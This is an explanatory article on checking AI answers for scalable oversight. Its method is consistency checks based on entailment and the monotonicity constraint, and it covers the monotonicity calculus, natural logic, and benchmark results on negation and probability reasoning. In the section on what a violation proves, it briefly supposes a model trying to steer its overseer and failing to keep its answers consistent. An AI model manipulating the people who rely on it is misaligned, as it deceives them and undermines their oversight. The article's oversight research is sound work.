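# Using logical monotonicity constraints to check AI judgments

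## Checking answers against each other when none can be checked alone

Under a monotonicity constraint, if one claim can be true only when a second is also true, the first cannot be more probable than the second. This follows from elementary probability theory and holds whatever the claims are about. AI safety researchers use the constraint because people now ask AI models questions they could not answer themselves, and often cannot tell whether a given answer is right. Even then, they can notice when two answers are inconsistent.

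The wider problem has the name scalable oversight: supervising an AI on questions that the overseer cannot answer or check directly. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to rely on the answers, usually a person, sometimes another system that the person already trusts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave a definition that recent papers still cite, under which the systems in question may outdo their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition concerns scarcity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits it to Dario Amodei and co-authors, who in 2016 asked how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight during training. Hiring more reviewers helps when attention is short. It does nothing when none of the reviewers can follow the chemistry,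 and consistency checks are for reviewers in that position. ("Amplified oversight", the term that Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer, is another name for the same field.)

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects that when AI agents do safety research, their mistakes will cluster among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that humans may be unable to evaluate some of their arguments. Several proposed remedies require elaborate setups. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that debate assumes one of the two is arguing for the correct answer, when the overseer doesn't know whether any model deserves trust. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.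 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a decision has to be made, the overseer is often a person looking at one answer from one model. That person can still ask the model another question.

Bowman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. The non-clinicians could try many prompts and accept only answers that stayed consistent, though Bowman and colleagues warn that this will not always work. The simplest check of this kind is to rephrase a question and see whether the answer changes. Entailment allows a less obvious check, in which two questions have different right answers and the overseer knows only how those answers must be related.

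### The rule and where it comes from

Take a drug company's finance director who has to decide whether to pay for further work on a new compound. The compound is supposed to act on three receptors, which are proteins that a drug can attach to and block. The director knows no pharmacology and asks a model for two probabilities:

- A: "the compound blocks all three receptors"
- B: "the compound blocks at least one"

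The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claim A, that the compound blocks all three receptors, and 0.4 to claim B, that it blocks at least one. The director can tell that this is a mistake without knowing any chemistry, because a compound that blocks all three receptors also blocks at least one, so B must be at least as probable as A.

Claim A entails claim B if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. Logicians usually define the idea for whole arguments. An argument is valid, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), when it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and entailment between two claims is the case with a single premise. The step from there to probabilities is short. Divide the situations in which B is true into those where A is true too and those where it is not (the compound blocks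 one receptor or two). These do not overlap, so their probabilities add:

$$\Pr(B) = \Pr(A) + \Pr(B \text{ and not } A)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so Pr(A) is at most Pr(B). The two are equal only when there is no chance that the compound blocks some of the receptors and misses others. This inequality is the monotonicity constraint, which requires a set of answers to give a statement no higher probability than any statement it entails.

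The same rule holds for chains of claims. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) states it as a proposition about language models and applies it to a chain running from "at least n" down to "at least 1". For the compound, the chain is "at least three", "at least two", "at least one". Suppose the model gives these claims probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. These are inconsistent, because "at least two" cannot be more probable than "at least one". An overseer who asked only about the first and last claims would miss this, since those two probabilities are in the right order.

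The constraint is the smallest case of a more general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. If a claim's uncertainty is one minus its probability, then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can never exceed the summed uncertainties of its premises. With one premise, this is the monotonicity constraint. With three, it gives the finance director a further check. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to each of "it blocks the first receptor", "it blocks the second" and "it blocks the third". Their uncertainties sum to 0.3, so claim A must get at least 0.7. It must also get at most 0.9, because A entails each of the three. If the model answered 0.5 for A, its answers would pass every pairwise comparison but would still be incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all, so at least one would be wrong.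 The director cannot insist on a lower bound tighter than 0.7, because some distribution reaches the bound exactly when the premises are consistent with each other and the argument needs every one of them, as it does here.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put all such rules into one form. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs to a model, and y₁, y₂ and so on the true answers, which nobody may know. A consistency rule has two parts, a relation P among inputs and a relation Q among answers, such that

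$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \dots)$$

When two questions stand in relation P, their true answers must stand in relation Q, so the model's answers should too. If they do not, at least one of them is wrong. In the receptor case, P is "the first claim entails the second" and Q is "the first number is no larger than the second". Fluri and colleagues give an example from football, in which a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Other choices of P and Q give other checks. For example, if P is "these two questions mean the same", Q is "the answers are nearly equal". Software engineers have long used this approach, which they call metamorphic testing, when they cannot say what any one run of a program should return. They check whether a relation holds across several runs instead.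 Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess engines, language model forecasts and bail decisions.

The overseer has to know that P holds. In the receptor example, that requires only an understanding of "all" and "at least one". When the claims use technical vocabulary, someone who cannot judge either claim may also be unable to tell whether one entails the other, which makes the method much less appealing for such claims.

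### What a violation proves

A violation is a set of answers that breaks a constraint. For a pair in which A entails B, researchers commonly measure its size as

$$\max(0,\; p(A) - p(B))$$

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the model gave. The receptor answers have a violation of 0.2. If the model had given 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the size would be zero, and it would also be zero for 0.1 and 0.9. Cutting the measure off at zero keeps a wide margin on one pair from cancelling a breach on another when someone averages over many pairs. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this measure for pairs of questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use it for chains and average it over neighbouring rungs. The choice affects the figures: a ladder of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 scores 0.1 on the average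 of neighbours and 0.2 if one compares only its ends.

Because A implies B, a model that answers yes to A and no to B has given at least one false answer. If the model gives probabilities instead, finding out whether the compound blocks the receptors would not show that 0.6 was a mistake. But the two probabilities are inconsistent, because no single distribution gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, so no body of evidence could support both.

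The size of the violation also sets a floor under the error. Let a and b be the probabilities that the evidence really supports. They obey the constraint, so a is at most b, and it follows that

$$p(A) - p(B) \;\leq\; \big(p(A) - a\big) + \big(b - p(B)\big)$$

The left side is 0.2, so the two errors on the right must add up to at least 0.2, and at least one of them must be 0.1 or more. The errors could be much larger. If the evidence in fact made A nearly hopeless and B nearly certain, both answers would be off by more than half the scale, and the violation would still be 0.2.

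When two forecasts conflict, we can't tell from the numbers alone which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues work through an election example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts conflict because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Raising the first to 0.50 or lowering the second to 0.40 would remove the conflict, but the figures give no reason to prefer either change. Averaging the two puts both at 0.45. If the true probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40, that improves both forecasts. If they were 0.40 and 0.30, it moves the second forecast slightly closer to the truth but makes the first, which was correct, wrong. To do better, someone has to look at the reasons behind each forecast.

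The cause is also unknown. The model may be wrong about the compound, or may have reasoned badly about one of the two questions. It may also have read them differently. If it took "blocks" to mean blocking at an ordinary dose in one question and at any dose in the other, it answered two questions with no entailment between them, and each answer might be defensible on its own. Or the model may be trying to steer the finance director and have failed to keep its answers consistent.

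Chance can also make answers inconsistent. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the director measures confidence by asking each question sixteen times and counting the yeses, and suppose that in the long run the model would answer yes to either question half the time. Luck alone will then put A ahead of B by 0.2 or more about once in nine attempts. Sixteen is a realistic number, since Matta and colleagues drew that many samples per question. How much of the inconsistency in real models comes from chance has to be measured. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, the same forecasting question four times and compared the spread in answers with the spread across paraphrases. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the violations larger than 0.2.

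Matta and colleagues argue that for some purposes the cause of a violation hardly matters. When confidence comes from repeated sampling, a violation may mean that the model has no coherent beliefs or that sampling is a poor way to measure them, and in either case the numbers can't be treated as probabilities. That is right about using the numbers, but what the overseer should do next still depends on the cause. More samples will fix noise, and a better-worded question will fix a misreading. An overseer who suspects manipulation, however, has reason to doubt the model's other answers too, including those that broke no rule.

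### False alarms and missed faults

A check is sound if it flags only real faults, and complete if it flags all of them. Fluri and colleagues favour soundness. They mainly use rules that hold without exception, and accept that they will find fewer faults as a result.

The check is sound only if the entailment is real. The entailment is clear in the receptor pair, but large tests need thousands of related questions, and researchers increasingly have language models write them. Yuan and colleagues had one model write ladders of nested events and a second model judge whether each event implied the next. The second model approved 1,562 of the 1,587 ladders in their test set. The researchers then read 50 of the approved ladders and found no bad ones, but they calculated that this result is compatible with a rate of bad ladders as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. When an automatically written test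 flags a single violation, researchers should therefore check the two questions before blaming the model.

The check cannot be complete, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other. Suppose the compound is inert and blocks nothing. A model that gives A 0.90 and B 0.95 is badly wrong about both but still passes. A model that answers 0.5 to everything also passes, and one that is nearly certain of whatever it is asked mostly passes. Matta and colleagues found that two common ways of reading a model's confidence produce scores bunched at the extremes, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. Even a model that picked its numbers at random would satisfy the rule on half of all pairs. Longer ladders are harder for a random guesser, who gets three rungs in order one time in six and five rungs one time in 120. They are no harder for a model that always gives the same number,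 or for one whose answers are wrong but consistent.

Fluri and colleagues note that for most properties it is difficult to prove that a model would obey a rule on every possible input, whereas one counterexample is enough to show that the model is inconsistent. An overseer should therefore treat a violation as firm evidence of a fault somewhere in the pair, but a pass as evidence only against faults that would have put the answers out of order. Mistakes about the chemistry often don't affect the order.

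### Other uses of the word "monotone"

The literature on these checks uses "monotone" in several related senses. So far, the word has described judgments that give a weaker claim at least as high a probability as any claim that entails it.

Monotonicity can also describe quantities over time. In the test that Fluri and colleagues call "monotonicity", a model predicts quantities for a series of future years, such as the total number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest, which cannot fall, or the men's 100-metre record, which cannot rise. The answers are amounts, not probabilities. One can often turn such a question into an entailment, since "at least 10,000 people will have climbed Everest by 2032" entails the same claim about 2036. But the two tests use different questions and measure violations differently.

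Non-monotonic logic is a different subject. It studies conclusions that a reasoner may withdraw when new information arrives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001).

Finally, linguists and logicians apply the word to places in a sentence. "The compound blocks a serotonin receptor" entails "the compound blocks a receptor". The place where the term changed is an upward context, meaning that a more general term can replace a more specific one there and the sentence stays true. Replacing "a" with "no" reverses the entailment, so "the compound blocks no receptor" entails "the compound blocks no serotonin receptor". The place is now a downward context, where a more specific term can replace a more general one. An overseer who misses the "no" will expect the two sentences' probabilities to be in the wrong order.

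## How sentence structure fixes what entails what, and whether models follow it

The "no" in "the compound blocks no receptor" is easy to spot, but longer sentences are harder. Most readers have to stop and think to see that if "No hospital that treated every patient closed" is true, it stays true when "person" replaces "patient". The monotonicity calculus is a mechanical procedure for such cases. It gives each place in a sentence a sign and uses the signs to work out which replacements keep the sentence true. An overseer who knows nothing about hospitals can use it to write pairs of claims and know in advance which one entails the other.

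Icard and Moss (2014) trace reasoning by replacement back to Aristotle in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*. In 1986, Johan van Benthem proposed an algorithm for marking the signs, and Víctor Sánchez-Valencia worked it out in 1991. The idea is familiar from algebra. In x − y, raising x raises the result and raising y lowers it, and you can tell this without knowing either number.

### A sign for each place

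Words like "every", "some" and "no" combine with two expressions, such as "patient" and "recovered" in "every patient recovered". Icard and Moss list a sign for each place. A plus marks an upward context, a minus marks a downward one, and a dot means that neither a more general nor a more specific term is a safe replacement in general.

| Word | Place of "patient" | Place of "recovered" |
|---|---|---|
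| every | − | + |
| some | + | + |
| no | − | − |
| not every | + | − |
| most | · | + |
| few | · | − |
| at least three | + | + |
| at most three | − | − |
| exactly three | · | · |

"Every patient recovered" entails "every elderly patient recovered" and, given that whoever recovers survives, "every patient survived". "Some elderly patient recovered" entails "some patient survived", where both terms become more general. "No patient survived" entails "no elderly patient recovered", where both become more specific.

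Small examples explain the dots. If six of ten patients recovered, but only one of the four elderly ones did, then most patients recovered and most elderly patients did not. If instead three of the four elderly patients recovered and nobody else did, then most elderly patients recovered and most patients did not. So neither "most patients recovered" nor "most elderly patients recovered" entails the other. "Exactly three" fails in the same way in both of its places. If three patients recovered, two of them fully, then "exactly three patients recovered" is true and "exactly three patients recovered fully" is false. If five recovered, three of them fully, the first sentence is false and the second is true.

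For an overseer, each sign becomes an inequality. Write S(u) for a sentence with the term u in some place, and let u be more specific than v. Then

$$\text{upward place: } p(S(u)) \leq p(S(v)) \qquad\qquad \text{downward place: } p(S(v)) \leq p(S(u))$$

A dot gives no inequality. A model may put either sentence ahead, and an overseer who flags the answers has raised a false alarm.

### Signs multiply

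The sign of a place inside a sentence is the product of the signs of every operator whose scope contains it, starting with a plus for the whole sentence. Two minuses make a plus, and any dot makes the result a dot.

In "No hospital that treated every patient closed", the word "no" puts a minus on the phrase "hospital that treated every patient". Inside the phrase, "treated" leaves the sign of its object alone. "Every" then puts another minus on "patient":

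$$(-) \times (+) \times (-) = (+)$$

In "No hospital that treated every patient closed", the word "patient" sits under two downward operators, "no" and "every". Its position is therefore upward, and the more general word "person" can replace it, so the sentence entails "No hospital that treated every person closed". Patients are people, so any hospital that treated every person also treated every patient, and according to the first sentence, none of those hospitals closed.

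The other words have only one minus above them. "Hospital" may become "children's hospital", "treated" may become "treated successfully", and "closed" may become "closed permanently". An overseer who noticed only the "no" would treat "patient" the same way, expect the reverse of the correct order, and mark correct answers as violations.

Sentence structure determines the direction of entailment for numbers, as it does for other terms. "Every trial with more than 100 patients succeeded" entails "every trial with more than 500 patients succeeded", a pattern Icard and Moss discuss using a sentence about plays that last too long. Without "every", the entailment reverses, since a trial with more than 500 patients has more than 100. Someone who puts a series of thresholds into longer sentences has to work out the direction again for each sentence.

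Words such as "any" and "at all" sound right almost only in downward places, so they provide a rough test for those places in English. "No one found any evidence" sounds right, but "Everyone found any evidence" does not. Icard and Moss describe work from 2009 that used this pattern to find downward words automatically, with 80% precision. But the test depends on the nearest operator. "No hospital that treated every patient with any symptoms closed" sounds fine, although "symptoms" is in an upward place in the sentence as a whole. The test can therefore give the wrong answer in the nested sentences where an overseer would most want help.

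In a 2003 study that Icard and Moss describe as suggestive but preliminary, Bart Geurts found that people had more trouble with valid syllogisms needing two monotonicity steps than with those needing one. But people can sometimes see that one sentence entails another without being sure what either means. For example, few speakers could say whether "Most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home" counts someone who knows two foreign languages and speaks only one of them at home. Either way, the sentence entails the version ending "at home or at work". The constraint therefore still holds under some vagueness, provided the model reads both sentences the same way.

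### What the calculus can derive

Icard, Moss and Tune (2017), in *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness*, turned this method into a formal system and proved its rules sound and complete. The system is a version of the typed lambda calculus, a standard notation in which every expression is either a basic item or a function that takes other expressions as input. It adds a plus, a minus or a dot to each function type. Every statement in the system is an inequality between expressions. For example, "marsupial ≤ mammal" means that marsupials are mammals, and an inequality between two sentences means that the first entails the second.

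The central rules cover applying a function to both sides of an inequality N ≤ O. A function with a plus keeps the order, and a function with a minus reverses it. Other rules chain inequalities together or swap one function for another. Icard and colleagues use these rules to derive "few marsupials deftly soar" from "all mammals run". Since "all" has a minus in its first place and marsupials are mammals, all marsupials run. A background assumption, that few members of any group fly if all of them run, gives "few marsupials fly". Soaring is flying and deftly soaring is soaring, and "few" has a minus in its second place, so few marsupials deftly soar. The assumption about running and flying is implausible, but the proof shows only that anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusion.

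Soundness means that any inequality the rules derive holds whenever the assumptions do. Completeness means that the rules can derive every inequality that holds in all structures satisfying the assumptions. A structure here is an interpretation that gives each expression a meaning consistent with its signs. Icard and colleagues also proved that, in a fully simplified expression, every occurrence of a variable has a plus exactly when the expression's meaning is monotone in that variable under every interpretation.

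The completeness result covers a broad class of structures, in which some functions may be absent. Linguists more often work with "full" structures, which contain every function between two domains, whether monotone, antitone (order-reversing) or neither. The 2017 paper left open whether the rules derive everything that is valid on full structures. This matters little to an overseer, because the rules are also sound on full structures, and soundness is what prevents false alarms.

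The other, more important limit is that this system represents a word only by its signs and whatever inequalities someone has supplied, while many obvious entailments depend on more than that. Icard and Moss point out that the calculus cannot derive "someone does not cry" from "not everyone cries", or "everyone who likes every clarinetist likes Pat" from "Pat is a clarinetist". It also contains no facts about the world, so marking signs cannot produce the fair inference that a floor made of Teflon and coated with motor oil is slippery. In the earlier receptor example, the director can compute the signs but has to get "every serotonin receptor is a receptor" from somewhere else.

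### Exclusion as well as entailment

Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning extended the method in the late 2000s under the name natural logic, which means inference on ordinary sentences without first translating them into formulas. Their system also tracks exclusion, as between "square" and "circular", which cannot both be true of the same thing. Given two sentences, it finds a series of small edits that turns one into the other. It then works out the relation each edit creates, projects that relation up through the sentence, and joins the results.

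These relations provide further probability checks. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities can sum to at most 1. If at least one of two claims must be true, their probabilities must sum to at least 1. For example, every possible number of patients satisfies "more than five patients recovered" or "fewer than eight patients recovered", so a model that gave these claims probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 would be incoherent. A monotonicity check would miss this error because neither claim entails the other.

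MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, applied such rules to ordinary text. Icard and Moss report that, on a public set of entailment problems, NatLog was right more often than a leading statistical system when it declared an entailment, but it found far fewer of them. A hybrid of the two had better overall accuracy than either. These results long predate modern language models, but an overseer who wants few false alarms should still care about NatLog's higher precision.

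### Where replacement fails

Conditionals are the best-known problem case. In elementary logic, "if A then C" is true whenever A is false or C is true, which makes the if-clause a downward place. "If she takes the drug, she will recover" should then entail "if she takes the drug with a blood thinner, she will recover", but hardly anyone would accept that inference. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis built theories of conditionals on which strengthening the if-clause is invalid. Other theorists keep the inference and explain the counterexamples by a shift in context, in which mentioning the blood thinner brings in possibilities that the original sentence had set aside.

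An overseer does not need to settle this. A model asked how likely the patient is to recover "if she takes the drug" will usually give a conditional probability, say 0.8. For the drug with a blood thinner, it may give 0.3. Both answers can be right, because adding a condition can raise or lower a conditional probability, but a checker built on the textbook rule would record a violation of 0.5. The checker can still use entailments in the main clause. If recovering entails surviving, then recovery given the drug can be no more probable than survival given the drug.

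"Only" causes a different problem, because it is disputed whether "only Ward 3 reported infections" entails "only Ward 3 reported fungal infections". If no other ward reported any infections, no other ward reported fungal ones, which suggests that the position is downward. But if all of Ward 3's infections were bacterial, the first sentence is true and the second seems false, or at least badly misleading. The answer depends on whether "only Ward 3 did it" states that Ward 3 did it or takes this for granted. The overseer can avoid the dispute by asking about "no ward other than Ward 3", which doesn't imply that Ward 3 itself reported any infections.

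In ordinary use, "every" carries a presupposition, something the sentence takes for granted, that there are things of the kind described. On the standard logical definition, "every patient over ninety recovered" is true if there were no patients over ninety, but most people would not call it true in conversation. A model might give "every patient recovered" 0.3 and "every patient over ninety recovered" 0.1 because it assigns a low probability to the trial having enrolled anyone that old. Those answers violate monotonicity under the standard definition but are reasonable under the ordinary reading. Even a textbook natural-logic inference can depend on this unstated assumption. Icard and Moss use the step from "every porcupine is nocturnal" to "not every porcupine is diurnal" as an illustration, and it is valid only if there are porcupines.

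Linguists have a name for an inference that holds whenever the conclusion's presuppositions are met: Strawson entailment, a term due to Kai von Fintel. It gives an overseer a usable constraint if both questions carry the presupposition explicitly. Let E be the event that it holds. If every situation in which E and A are true is one in which B is true, then

$$p(A \mid E) \leq p(B \mid E)$$

So the overseer should ask about both claims "supposing the trial had patients over ninety". If the overseer adds the supposition to only one claim, the entailment between the claims doesn't constrain the order of the two numbers.

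Adding an adjective to a noun does not always make it more specific. An elderly patient is a patient, but a former patient is not, and an alleged infection may not be an infection. There is also dispute over whether verbs such as "believes" and "ought" preserve entailment, for example whether someone who believes a claim also believes what it entails.

### Whether a language model's own probabilities encode entailment

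There is some theoretical support for an overseer getting entailments from the model itself instead of from the grammar. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the people who wrote the training text, the probabilities of pieces of text determine which sentences entail which. These are probabilities that a sentence will be written, not that it is true, and a true sentence can be rare because nobody bothers to write it.

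The simplest case assumes speakers who pick at random, with equal chances, among the sentences they believe. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose, for example, that John has either one cat or two, with equal probability. A speaker who knows the number chooses at each step, with equal probability, between stopping and saying any true sentence from "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". The speaker therefore has two options if John has one cat and three if he has two. The text "John has two cats. John has a cat." has probability ½ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/18. "John has two cats. John has two cats." has the same probability, because "John has a cat" is true whenever "John has two cats" is, so having two cats entails having a cat. The text "John has a cat. John has two cats." also has probability 1/18, since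 it can occur only if John has two cats. But "John has a cat. John has a cat." can occur in either case and has probability 13/72. These last two probabilities differ, so having a cat does not entail having two.

Nobody talks like that. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers do. The probability of a text grows exponentially with the information it gives a listener and shrinks exponentially with its cost, for instance its length. For such speakers,

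$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops there. Each side compares saying y with stopping. On the right, y has just been said, so saying it again tells the listener nothing. If x entails y, saying y after x is equally useless, and the two ratios agree.

The assumptions are strong. The listener must fully absorb every sentence at first hearing, so repeating it adds nothing. For every possible state of the world, there must be some probability that a writer believes it. And the model must match the true distribution of text exactly, even for sequences such as yy that hardly anybody writes. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting frequencies in a corpus would work for four-word sentences with about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million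 times as many. They recovered entailments better than chance from simple statistical models, but in an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible worlds.

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the theorem on real models. Its score was the logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus the logarithm of the right-hand one. By the theorem, entailed pairs should score about zero and other pairs higher. The paper computed this score with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 on four large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. The score separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance and better than a baseline that used only length, and better language models generally separated them better, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. Entailed sentences were more probable as continuations, whereas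 the theorem's speakers would have avoided them. Only some special cases, mainly sentences built on "and" and "or" or on numbers, followed the original prediction.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves to explain or sum up what they have said. In samples from books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles, the researchers found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. They expected about 0.001% if speakers avoided redundancy. The 2024 paper gives only a preliminary account of how to add this repetition to the theory.

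The text probabilities of real models carry some information about entailment, but the formula backed by a proof gets the direction of entailment backwards on most ordinary text. The reversed formula is an empirical regularity with many errors. Neither is reliable enough to certify a constraint. Even a perfect result would not show that a model's stated confidence obeys the constraint, since that depends on how the model answers when asked.

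### Negation in current models

The first tests of monotonicity inference are now mainly of historical interest. MED appeared in 2019 and MoNLI in 2020, and further sets on negation and its scope followed over the next few years. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) summarise the shared finding that models of the time often failed when the words, the scope or the negation changed. These failures did not occur because monotone meanings are hard for neural networks to learn. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) describes experiments in which networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" alongside the artificial "at least 6 or at most 2". The more monotone a quantifier was, the more easily the networks learned it.

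Some small current models handle negation well in short, clear sentences. Doan and colleagues gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. With one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B chose correctly 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Adding or removing a "not" in the relevant statement moved Qwen3-8B's preference between true and false 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. These were two of the better models of the seven that the researchers screened. Four of the seven got fewer than 60% right when the claim and the statement described different events. The task also has no "every" or "most", so it tests whether a model can compare two polarities, not whether it can work out a polarity from a nested sentence.

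Models do much worse on open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 examples from six existing benchmarks by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" When eight models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The pattern of failures suggests that the models are not just treating the negation as a typing error, as a person might with such odd questions.

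The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open-weight models to find out why. A negated question weakens the components that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens others that promote a default alternative of the right kind ("Paris"). This process does not use "Madrid" to decide what to rule out. When the original answer has strong support, the weakening may be too small to stop the model from repeating it.

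The same failure may affect probability judgments. Suppose a model overlooks "no" and gives "the compound blocks no receptor" a probability of 0.9 and "the compound blocks no serotonin receptor" 0.6, when the second claim should be at least as probable as the first. The overseer would be right to flag an error, but the model may know the pharmacology well. If confidence makes the error more likely, such violations would cluster on the questions the model knows best.

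A model also has to identify which words a "not" affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested two small models on this task, giving them ten worked examples. Qwen3-4B was right 76% of the time when it copied the words out, 70% when it put brackets around them, 33% when it had to name only the last word, and never when it had to label each word 0 or 1. All four formats require the same knowledge of the sentence, so an overseer who used a small model to mark signs would be testing its grasp of the output format as well as its grammar.

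Sometimes the problem is an ambiguous question. "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" may mean that somebody has established this, or that the records mention no allergy. On the second reading, a new entry can overturn the conclusion. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a specified reading of "not". They generated 120 sets of rules, solved each with software under four definitions of negation, and asked six models for the answer under each definition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right. The older o4-mini got 94.8%, and most of its errors were in cases where the correct answer was "undefined". The three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the definition, and changed their answers on more than half of the logically identical reorderings of the rules. Stating the intended reading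 therefore seems to be enough for a strong model, but it may not help a weaker one much.

### Inferences with "probably"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) is the study closest to the monotonicity constraint. One of its patterns infers "it is probable that Savir will be at the party" from "it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will be at the party". This matches the constraint that if "A and B" is likely enough to count as probable, then A is too. The reverse inference is a fallacy, because Savir and Ashwin can each have a 60% chance of coming while the chance that both come is 36%.

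Hasan and colleagues ran 29 models on the benchmark, which has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid and three invalid patterns. They turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed, so the results are for immediate yes-or-no answers and may well understate what the models could do with reasoning on. Because a model that always answers yes will score well on valid patterns, they scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where yes was correct and its accuracy on questions where no was correct. Random guessing gives 0.5, and only nine models scored higher. Gemma 4 31B was highest at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

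Negated questions caused much of the best models' weakness. On affirmative questions, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of valid inferences and rejected 98% of invalid ones. The wording of the negation also affected accuracy, which across all models was 58% for questions beginning "Is it false that" and 29% for those beginning "Does it not follow that". The 29% is partly due to the scoring, because in ordinary English someone who thinks an inference follows would naturally answer yes to "Does it not follow?" Only ten of the 29 models beat chance even when the researchers counted just the affirmative questions, so negation does not explain why most of the others failed.

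Comparing the two conjunction patterns shows which models tell them apart. The figures are for affirmative questions. In the valid pattern, the question was about either the first or the second person named. The fallacy involved either two people doing one activity or one person doing two.

| Model | Accepts "probably both, so probably this one" (first / second name) | Rejects "probably each, so probably both" (two people / two activities) |
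|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 100% | 96.5% / 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% / 95% | 99% / 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% / 66% | 95% / 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% / 98% | 100% / 4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% / 99% | 0% / 0% |

The smallest Qwen model looks flawless on the valid pattern because it outputs "yes" for nearly everything. A test containing only true entailments would have made it look reliable at judging entailment.

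Such tests can include invalid patterns. Hasan and colleagues, for example, list as valid the inference from "probably, if A then B" to "B is at least as likely as A". Suppose Savir has a 90% chance of coming, and Ashwin has a 60% chance and comes only if Savir does. Then "if Savir comes, Ashwin comes" is probable on either common reading (70% if it means "Savir doesn't come, or Ashwin does", and two-thirds if it means the probability that Ashwin comes given that Savir does), yet Ashwin is less likely to come than Savir. The prompt they print states the conditional without "probably", and that version is valid. They acknowledge that the pattern rests on assumptions a competent reasoner could contest, and nine models still scored above chance without it and one other debatable pattern.

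### When a model supplies the entailments

One model can write the questions while another verifies the entailments, as with the ladders of Yuan and colleagues. If the verifier accepts a pair with no entailment, the check may flag a model that answers both questions correctly. If it rejects a real entailment, the test loses that pair and any fault it would have revealed. Getting an entailment backwards is the worst error, because correct answers can then count as violations while incoherent ones pass.

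Judging by the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would tend to reject good pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept some bad ones. The figures come from sentences containing "probably", so they are not error rates for verifying plain entailments, which ought to be easier. They show that two capable models can err in opposite directions, which can't be seen from a single accuracy figure.

Even a verifier with a low error rate can cause a large share of false alarms, because the models under test rarely break the constraint. Suppose a verifier passes 1,000 pairs, of which 20 are not entailments, and the tested model breaks the constraint on 1% of the genuine ones. That gives about ten real violations. The answers to the 20 bad pairs can fall in either order, so perhaps half of those pairs will also look like violations. About half of the flagged pairs would then be false alarms, and that share would rise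 if the tested model improved and the verifier didn't.

When the same model writes the pairs and answers them, the check can also miss the model's mistakes. A model that misreads "No hospital that treated every patient closed" may expect the wrong order when writing the test and give the same wrong order when answering, so the check records a pass. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

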